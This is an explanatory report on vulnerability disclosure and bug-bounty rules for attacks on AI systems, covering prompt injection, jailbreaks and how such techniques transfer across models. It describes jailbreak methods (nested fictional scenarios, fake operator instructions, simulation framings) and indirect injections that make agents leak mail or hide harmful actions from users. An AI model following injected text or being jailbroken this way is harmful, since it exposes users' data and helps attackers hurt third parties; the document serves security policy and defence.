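# Vulnerability disclosure and bounty rules for AI attack techniques that recur across products

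## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what prompt injection and jailbreaks are

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in a product to those responsible for it and, once they have had time to act, to the public. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder first reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the parties agree on when to publish it. The *CERT Guide to CVD* describes a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and publishing the flaw along with its remedy. The guide is the manual of CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such cases since 1988.

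A vendor's disclosure programme is its published set of rules for receiving vulnerability reports. A programme that pays for valid reports is a bug bounty. Some vendors add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith under the rules.

AI companies have extended vulnerability disclosure programmes to attacks on language models, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. In both, an attacker gets a system to misbehave, usually using only text. Wording that works against one product often works against others, sometimes including competitors' models, but disclosure programmes deal with one flaw in one vendor's product.

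### One flaw from report to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, in which operators apply the remedy to running systems. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a patch, and the reporter confirms that the patch works. Some cases involve a coordinator, a third party that passes the report to all affected vendors and manages the timing. Phases can recur in one case because, as CERT/CC notes, each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently.

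A flaw in curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, went from report to publication in eleven days in 2023. curl can send traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server, using the SOCKS5 protocol, which limits host names to 255 bytes. For a longer name, curl switched from having the proxy look up the address to looking it up itself, but it reset the variable that recorded this switch whenever it resumed a slow connection. It could then copy the long name into a memory area too small to hold it and overwrite adjacent memory, an error called a heap buffer overflow. curl's lead developer introduced the bug in February 2020 while rewriting the function, and it remained in the code for 1,315 days, according to the developer's account, *how i made a heap overflow in curl* (2023).

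Curl's advisory *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023) says that Jay Satiro reported the bug on 30 September 2023 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Such a fault is easy to reproduce because its conditions are exact: a slow enough exchange with the proxy, a host name longer than the memory area, and a memory area smaller than 65,541 bytes. With default settings, applications that used curl's library met the last condition, but the command-line tool did not. Larger vendors often make confirmation a separate step. Lachlan Davidson reported a critical flaw in React, a library for building web interfaces, through Meta's bug bounty on 29 November 2025. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day, and React (2025) published the fix on 3 December.

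The curl maintainers rated their flaw "High" and classified it as a heap overflow in CWE, a public catalogue of types of weakness. Satiro also wrote the patch, which makes curl return an error when the name is too long, and the maintainers added an automated test for that case. On 3 October they told a mailing list for operating system distributors about the flaw, and the entry in Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38545 curl* (2023) dates from the same day. The flaw was now under embargo, meaning that those who knew of it kept it from the public so that it could be fixed. Red Hat's patch became visible a few hours before the embargo ended, and the company apologised. Satiro received 4,660 US dollars, the largest bounty for a curl flaw up to then.

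On 11 October the project released version 8.4.0, the advisory and an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. A "numbering authority", often the vendor, issues each CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a record must identify at least one affected product and should identify the fixed versions. Both were easy to identify for curl, because versions 7.69.0 to 8.3.0 had the flaw and 8.4.0 did not.

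### What has to hold for this to work

The curl case went smoothly because the code had an identifiable owner, the flaw appeared every time the conditions for it were met, a patch removed it, and users could check their version number to see whether they had the patch. Each of these is doubtful for attacks on AI systems.

Ownership of a flaw is complicated even for ordinary software. Many applications contain curl's library, so the flaw was also in other companies' products, but one corrected release fixed the flaw for everyone who installed it. AI products have a similar supply chain, in which a model developer trains a model and a deployer builds a product on it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They point out that a report about a product may concern a model that the deployer does not control,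 and that the researcher may not know which model it is. When a technique works on models from several developers, the models may have no code in common, in which case no developer's fix would protect the others' models.

An attack on a language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because the model's output usually involves some chance. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that people expect them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that one unwanted message got through is of little use, but a report of an easy method for getting messages through may call for changes beyond the next routine retraining. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask reporters to state how often the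 undesired output appears for relevant prompts. A vendor can then check that frequency, though someone still has to decide how high it must be to matter.

To patch the flaw, curl's maintainers only had to change how the program handled an overlong name. Cattell and colleagues write that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. In policy statements that Piao and colleagues collected, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly", and Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

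Finally, most consumer models run on the vendor's own servers. Users do not see which version they are using, and after a fix, outsiders can no longer reproduce the old fault to compare. A fix in one version may also be missing from the next. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep the data behind each accepted report and rerun it periodically, which would do for a model roughly what the new test case does for curl.

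### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if its user or operator had written it. The software developer Simon Willison named it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. The web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition, which requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer.

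In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the product. For example, a deployer might build a translation page by placing an instruction to translate before whatever visitors enter. A visitor then enters a request for a limerick, and the page writes one instead of translating the request. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text where the system will read it later, such as in a web page or an e-mail. For example, the owner of a recipe site might hide a line on a page asking AI systems to mention penguins. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise the recipe then gets a summary that mentions penguins, without knowing why.

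The penguins are harmless, but if the assistant is an agent, a system that can act on its user's behalf, the hidden line could make it forward the user's private mail. The victim would then be the user, who asked only for a summary. An injection's severity depends on what the system can access. Cattell and colleagues note that a basic chatbot may not be vulnerable in any meaningful sense, while one with access to mail or a calendar needs safeguards and proper disclosure. Piao and colleagues cite a real flaw, since patched, in the AI code editor Cursor, where a prompt injection could make the agent run arbitrary code.

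### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. For example, suppose a developer has trained a model not to swear. The model refuses a plain request for swear words, but it writes them when a user asks for a scene from a play with a foul-mouthed pirate. The user gets the output they wanted, and no third party has added anything to the conversation.

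Any harm therefore falls on others. If the safeguard was meant to withhold help with fraud or weapons, the people at risk are the eventual targets, who may never have used the product. Piao and colleagues found that Google rejected jailbreak reports partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is correct about accounts and data, but it doesn't account for harm to the targets.

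Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters because many vendors have different rules for the two, and a researcher who uses the wrong label may send a valid report to a programme that excludes it.

### Universal and transferable techniques

A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests on one model. A transferable technique works, with little or no change, on several models or products. The two properties are independent. If the pirate scene only gets one model to swear, it is neither universal nor transferable. If the same framing also gets every other kind of forbidden answer from that model, it is universal. If it makes rival companies' models swear too, it is transferable, though perhaps not universal on any of them.

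A technique's universality mainly affects how serious the problem is for one developer, while its transferability determines how many organisations need to know about it. Longpre and Appel say that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, although how often depends on the technique and the models.

An instance is one technique working in one product or model version. A technique that works on four models, each used in five products, may have twenty product instances, not counting older versions. It may have fewer, since a deployer can add protections that the bare model lacks.

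### Where a fix can go

A model developer can retrain the model so that it no longer responds to the technique. The developer or a deployer can instead add a safety classifier, a second model that screens inputs or outputs. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a language model that can produce hate speech and a detector that blocks it, where the model has the fault but the complete system does not. A deployer can also change the product, for instance by making an agent ask its user before it sends anything or by denying it access to mail.

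These repairs differ in how much they cover. Retraining can help every product that moves to the new model, but not products built on another developer's model. A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. A change to one product may remove the danger there completely, so the vendor can truthfully close the report as fixed even if the technique still works everywhere else.

The layer can also affect whether a problem enters the CVE catalogue. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A jailbreak that gets past a safety classifier would therefore probably not count in most cases. It is easier to record a flaw in a product that gives untrusted text too much authority and so causes an agent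 to leak mail.

### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of security policy. Cattell and colleagues consider this kind of definition too narrow for machine learning, since many of the problems people report in models, such as bias, are not security breaches. They propose the wider term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the vendor's model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits. A reporter would submit samples with the outputs that the model should not have given. The vendor could reject the report because the samples do not support it, because the behaviour is out of scope, or on statistical grounds. The reporter could then appeal to an independent panel.

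This would bring many jailbreaks within the rules, but whether a particular one counted would depend on each vendor's documentation. Cattell and colleagues accept that a behaviour can be reportable in one model and not in another, and they describe the card for one Mistral model as too sparse for their process. A technique that worked equally well on two models could therefore count as a flaw in only one of them. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose bringing widespread uses of a model into scope even if the vendor has not listed them.

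The opposing, outcome-based view is that the mechanism hardly matters. As Piao and colleagues explain it, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and existing policies already cover it. They suggest that most vendors take this view, since 82% have no AI-specific disclosure policy. That inference is weak, because the 82% include 96 companies with no disclosure channel at all, and their silence isn't evidence of a considered position. The argument is strong for prompt injection that exposes data or takes unauthorised actions. It is much weaker for jailbreaks, whose output may endanger third parties without compromising any account or server.

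The CVE Program has not fully settled the matter. Minutes from before a 2025 conference show that the CVE Board, its governing body, was awaiting a working group's document on CVE numbers for AI-related vulnerabilities. At another meeting, the Board discussed the need to separate vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The 2026 rules forbid numbering authorities from deciding based on the type of technology alone, so they can no longer refuse a number solely because the technology is AI. Under the same rules, an authority that cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning a number.

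Under both views, a report is judged against a single system, either by its model card or by its data and functions. Neither view includes a procedure for a technique that works in twenty systems. Current programmes mostly rely on per-instance reporting, in which each vendor receives, judges and pays for its own instance. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find a flaw tell just one AI developer, and other affected firms hear nothing. They propose a coordination centre to route reports to everyone concerned. This would be a step towards class-wide disclosure, which handles a technique once for all affected vendors, with shared notice and timing. How do per-instance rules work when one technique has many instances, and would a shared process work better?

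## How far one attack technique carries across products and models

Researchers have measured how far attack techniques transfer by running public competitions and by replaying stored attacks on other models. Their results range from almost no transfer to transfer in most cases. This range is partly due to differences between the models, and the rest is due to differences in what each study counted as a success and as the same technique.

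### The same wording on eight systems

*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025; VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks that each worked on several vendors' systems with "almost the exact same syntax". In the first, the attacker asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards supposedly don't apply. In the second, the attacker asks the model how it should not reply to a request and then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. The note lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI as vulnerable to the first jailbreak, and all of these except Meta AI as vulnerable to the second.

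The note gives no success rates, numbers of attempts or model versions, so the jailbreaks may have worked much better on some systems than on others. Vendors did not confirm the list. The text names DeepSeek as affected by the first jailbreak, but DeepSeek's own entry reads "Not Affected". The company's statement calls the report a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability, so it seems to have disputed the category and not the behaviour. The other six vendors' entries all read "Unknown".

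### Why techniques transfer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. One attack technique may therefore work on many of these products. But two products that use the same family may run different versions, so a shared family doesn't prove that both are vulnerable.

Models from different developers also share a weakness, which David C describes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives its instructions and any outside text as one sequence and predicts what comes next, without separating the two. Developers can train it to give priority to its instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the outside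 text. SQL injection, the database attack after which Willison named prompt injection, has a reliable remedy because a program can send the database its command and the user's text separately, and the database then never runs the text as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

The missing boundary between instructions and data explains why prompt injection is possible on all current models, but not why a particular wording works on one model and fails on another. It explains less about jailbreaks, where the forbidden request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Similar training is a more likely reason that jailbreaks transfer between models.

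Research on whether attacks transfer between models goes back at least to 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a program to find text that an attacker could add to a forbidden request. The models of that time are now obsolete. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) still described transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, and they looked for measurements that would predict it.

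The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. Another model scored how much harmful help each response gave, from 0 to 1. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its mean score over the ten responses and counted it as successful on a model if the highest score was at least 0.5.

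Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly in its internal activations, then compared the two models' lists. The more the lists overlapped, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

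In three experiments, the researchers then made one model more similar to another by training it on the other's answers to harmless requests. They mixed in some of the trained model's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. Jailbreaks developed on the model after this training worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. A developer who trains a model on a rival's outputs may therefore acquire some of the rival's weaknesses, even if those outputs contain nothing harmful. But the experiments used only open-weight models, and nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison of internal activations for closed ones.

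### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan AI, which runs public contests in attacking AI systems, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The agents had simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and the participant had to obtain another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

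The organisers then tried the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that broke the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have similar weaknesses, which is consistent with the shared-training explanation. The organisers also found templates that an attacker could reuse by inserting a new harmful request. One template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, from two other developers, it worked in 33%.

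The organisers selected 4,700 attacks, up to five for each model and scenario, and ran them on 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest, were also vulnerable.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of ten would succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A success rate of nearly 100% after ten attempts is therefore possible even if most individual attempts fail. The percentages also depend on the denominator. The successes amount to about 3.4% of all attempts, but the paper's average of 12.7% is per user session.

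### The 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection

A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. For example, text in a marketing e-mail might make an assistant mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary.

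Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model has a firm boundary between instructions and data, so that can't explain the seventeenfold difference. Dziemian and colleagues point to the model family and how its developer trained it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the contest and employs some of the paper's authors, but participants saw only anonymous model names, so they are unlikely to have favoured one company's models.

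To measure transfer, the researchers chose up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the 13 models and on two others. The results depended mainly on which model an attack had originally broken:

| Model that the attacks had broken | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
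| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, more than 10% on each of the rest |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The first row is more striking than it looks, because attacks often fail even when repeated on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, reruns on the original model succeeded at least half the time. An attack written for Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have worked about as reliably on some rival models as on Opus 4.5 itself.

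Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The data also fit a simpler explanation based on selection. An attack that gets past the best defences is probably a strong one, and most strong attacks also work on weaker models. The first row covers only 44 attacks, and a small number of skilled participants contributed a large share of the contest's successes. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the transfer rates.

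If the pattern holds, the developer with the most robust model would receive the reports that matter most to other developers. After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set of attacks.

Neither contest sampled deployed products. In the 2026 contest, participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any extra classifiers or filters. Real attackers usually know less and face more layers of defence, but they can try again over several exchanges, which the contest did not allow. A 50% transfer rate between two models therefore doesn't mean that half of such attacks would work in the products built on them.

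### Old attacks on newer models

Of the 2,679 attacks from the 2026 contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. No participant had attacked Gemini 3 Pro, which was one of the two models added after the contest. The comparison favours the newer model because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on the older one. At most 369 were chosen this way, and even if all of them had worked on the older model again, about 36% of the rest would have worked on it too, so the newer model does seem more resistant.

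In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) found much less transfer between four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. A search program developed a varied set of up to 288 jailbreaks against each generation, and Mitra replayed each set on the other three. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks produced harmful answers on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did on other generations.

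These figures are not directly comparable with those from the contest. Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already succeeded, while Mitra's sets included many that had failed on their original target. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, defines a transfer ratio that corrects for this:

γ = η / α

Here α is the success rate on the source model, η is the rate on the target model, and γ is η/α. For the attacks developed against Gemma 3, α is 33.7% and η on Gemma 4 is 2.4%, so γ is about 0.07. For the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, γ is at least 0.44 on every other model, since α cannot exceed 100%. The two studies therefore still differ, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

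The first version of the paper counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, 44% to 46% of replayed attacks worked on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, but most of these answers contained nothing harmful. Even the stricter count is uncertain, because when Mitra rechecked 46 "harmful" labels with a larger judging model, it gave the same label to only 34. The study covers one model family with three runs per model, too few for statistical significance. Still, a newer model isn't always safer, since Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 in every run.

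The choice of judge matters in other studies too. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label 330 responses to jailbreaks, counting a response as a success only if it fully answered the harmful question. The paper's rates imply that 73 passed. When the researchers applied earlier studies' judging methods to the same responses, one method accepted about 305 and another accepted none. Using their own method, they retested 11 published jailbreak techniques on 12 Llama and GPT models. The techniques generally succeeded less often on newer models. Some also did much worse than their inventors had reported, often because the techniques reworded the harmful question so much that the model answered a different one.

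Attacks on xAI's Grok models seem to have lasted longer than those on Gemma. *REPRO* (2026), a study of a program that generates jailbreaks, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. The study did not measure how often, so this is only an impression. The adaptation could explain much of the difference, because Mitra replayed each prompt on Gemma unchanged. An attacker can easily change a few words, so tests with fixed prompts probably understate how long a technique stays useful.

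### Techniques that stay with one model or product

Most successful attacks in the 2025 contest suited one combination of model and scenario, and only a minority transferred widely. The organisers of the 2026 contest published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Someone who finds such an attack has little reason to alert every vendor, but they would have to test it on other models to know how far it transfers.

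An attack may fail to carry over to a second model because that model has better safeguards or because it is less capable. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the instructions and gave incoherent answers. The same technique may start to work when the developer releases a more capable version. Other techniques depend on format. Text that imitates a model's private reasoning was the most successful strategy in the 2026 contest, but several others transferred better, possibly because different models mark their reasoning in different ways.

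Transfer from weaker to stronger models is rare in the contest data, but it does happen. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested conversational jailbreaks that a program had developed on open-weight models. Jailbreaks developed on smaller models worked poorly on the largest open-weight model in the study, but those developed on a single open-weight model worked at high rates on closed commercial models without any changes. So a finder who has tested an attack only on an open-weight model can't assume that commercial models are safe from it.

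How well an attack technique carries over also depends on the agent's task. Dziemian and colleagues ranked attack strategies separately for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen, and only one strategy was among the leading strategies for more than one type of agent. Permissions also differ between products. In a product whose agent cannot run commands, the wording behind the Cursor flaw might still mislead the model, but the product would not have the same vulnerability because the attack couldn't run any code.

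### What counts as the same technique

A single success rate doesn't show whether a technique is narrow or affects many vendors, but according to *SoK*, 20 of 28 earlier studies reported nothing else about the attacks. The review proposes a concentration index. To calculate it, one divides a technique's success rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all models, squares each result, and adds up the squares. A technique that works on only one of four models scores 1, and one that works equally well on all four scores 0.25, even if it succeeds only 1% of the time on each. The index is therefore useful only alongside the success rates.

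Any such measure also needs a rule for when two attacks are the same, and the studies use different rules. Mitra's replays used exact prompts. Huang and colleagues tested published methods, each of which can produce many prompts. CERT/CC's note requires only nearly identical wording and doesn't define "nearly". *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, notes that jailbreaks often circulate as slight variants and that test settings differ between papers, which makes results hard to compare over time.

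The two Gray Swan contests used several definitions of an attack. In the transfer tests, an attack was an exact text. To find templates, the researchers grouped texts by a numerical measure of similarity, with a threshold of 0.9 in 2025 and 0.8 in 2026. They also sorted attacks into broad strategies, nearly all of which transfer. In 2025, one strategy presented the attacker's text as new instructions from the system's operator, and variants of it broke every model in every scenario.

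The largest group of similar texts in the 2026 contest contains 63 successful attacks, all by the same participant, which tell the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Whether they count as 63 attacks or one depends on whether attacks are defined by exact wording or by template. If attacks are grouped by strategy, these belong with thousands of other attempts, many of which look quite different.

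## Which attacks disclosure programmes accept

Someone who finds a technique that works on eight companies' systems has to check each company's rules. Many AI vendors have no rules for receiving reports, and most of the others have rules that don't mention AI attacks. The few whose rules do mention them tend to accept prompt injection and exclude jailbreaks.

### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, in nine AI-related categories. Grouping the products by company gave them 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the security contact files that some websites publish, on three bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% offered bug bounties, 16% had programmes that didn't pay, and 8% gave only a contact address.

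Only 48 vendors in the sample (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten (71%) accepted it. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, three (27%) accepted them. These acceptance rates describe about 5% and 4% of the sample, not the whole industry. With so few policies, one more vendor accepting jailbreaks would raise that rate to 36%.

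Vendors agreed much more when their policies named a harm instead of a method. All nine policies that mentioned access to data accepted reports of it, and all eight that mentioned authorisation flaws accepted reports of those. A researcher who has used a jailbreak to read another customer's data would therefore do better to report the data access and describe the jailbreak as the means. But the same technique can cause different harms in different products, so each vendor could receive a different description of it. Anyone who compared the reports later might not see that they had the same cause.

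Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These say which AI reports they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 add AI products or attacks to their existing lists, and eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** Their policies don't mention AI. Cursor is one of them, although it patched the prompt injection flaw in its code editor. For 49 of these vendors, a bug bounty platform's form offers AI categories, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the vendor accepts it.
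- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven reject all AI reports, and the other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind.

"Restrictive" is a misleading label for those 96, which may be young companies without a security team. The counts also don't match, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that reject AI reports add up to 53 vendors that mention AI, not 48.

The rules also change quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of them about scope or eligibility. They classed OpenAI as a vendor with a separate, unpaid channel, but in March 2026 the company opened a paid programme for AI safety reports.

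### What the largest developers accept in 2026

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injection if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive data or take a harmful action (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope.

Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's public bug bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code. The rules don't name prompt injection, but Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to make Claude Code, its coding agent, run commands without the user's permission. Google has a separate reward programme for AI products, which excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections that affect only content, according to Briefly's news summary *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

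Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Both are campaigning to change the rules, but their account of Google's exclusions matches Google's own.

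| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party prompt injection, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Success at least 50% of the time for prompt injection; "plausible and material harm" for other agent actions |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept |
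| Google, AI reward programme | Attacks that leak data or model parameters, or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, content-related prompt injection | Enough detail for staff to reproduce the fault |
| Meta | Conventional flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Jailbreaks and model content | Consistent reproduction |
| xAI | Conventional flaws | "Model issues" | Not applicable to model issues, which go to a safety e-mail address |

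Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI systems. According to Piao and colleagues, it defines adversarial perturbation, one type of attack, as input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". An input that works on one attempt in three would not meet that definition, even if it worked equally often on every model.

Under these rules, vendors judge an attack by its effect in one product. Suppose the hidden line on the recipe page works on several companies' assistants, and one version makes them mention penguins while another makes them forward the user's mail. The penguin version is out of scope at Google, and OpenAI would reject it because it harms nobody. The mail version would qualify at OpenAI if it worked at least half the time. Both versions hijack the assistant in the same way, but a vendor that receives only the penguin report has no obligation to investigate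 that method.

OpenAI's 50% threshold has some justification, because it spares staff from chasing failures they may never see again. But it suits attacks on single victims better than text attackers leave in public places. A web page that hijacked one agent in ten would fall far below the threshold but still hijack about 100 of the first 1,000 agents to read it. Attacks in the 2026 contest also succeeded at very different rates on different models, so the same text could be reportable for one model and not for another.

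Vendors also differ in which risks they leave to the user. Claude Code has a mode that accepts its edits automatically, in which it can change any file in its working directory. Other software on the machine may then run the changed file. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. Anthropic might reject a report of a prompt injection that relied on this behaviour, while a competitor might accept the same attack as a flaw in its own coding agent.

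### Programmes that do accept jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties but run other programmes for finding them. Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement to join the programme described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). They then look for universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's safety classifiers and produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions.

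OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was a temporary campaign limited to GPT-5. It asked for a single prompt that would make the model answer ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat without triggering moderation.

Both programmes reward universality but not transferability. At OpenAI, a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions from GPT-5 and worked on no other model would have met the full conditions. One that got a single answer from every commercial model would have earned at most a discretionary award, although many more companies would have needed to know about it. This is reasonable for a developer testing its own safeguards, but it means that nobody has to find out whether a submitted jailbreak also works elsewhere.

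In 2026 Anthropic also opened a programme for jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. The programme excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic already publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, that Anthropic doesn't pay, and that researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the American government had reportedly prompted the suspension of access to the model days after its launch.

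Anthropic's rules therefore depend on what the jailbreak produces. This suits a narrow jailbreak, but a universal one works across subjects by definition, so someone who finds a technique that gets both biological and cyber help from Claude could report it to a confidential programme, an open one or both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other dangerous subjects to have an open channel like the cyber programme, and want other developers to copy it.

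### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explained why it excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounty. It said that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google also found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because it pays only the first reporter. Finally, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, and preventing them all may be impossible.

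The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session ignores the jailbreak's eventual targets, and it has a further problem with transferable techniques. Google's original rules (2023) excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools". OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only return information easily found with a search engine. These exclusions make sense for a single product, because a company achieves little by blocking an answer that anyone can look up.

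A transferable jailbreak makes the same answer available from several companies' models. Each company could treat its rivals' models as the "other tools" and correctly argue that its own fix would achieve little, yet the answer would become much harder to get if they all fixed the problem. Google's examples were public code scanners and answers already online, so applying the rule to rival models would stretch it. Still, a programme that assesses one product at a time cannot account for the benefit of a joint fix.

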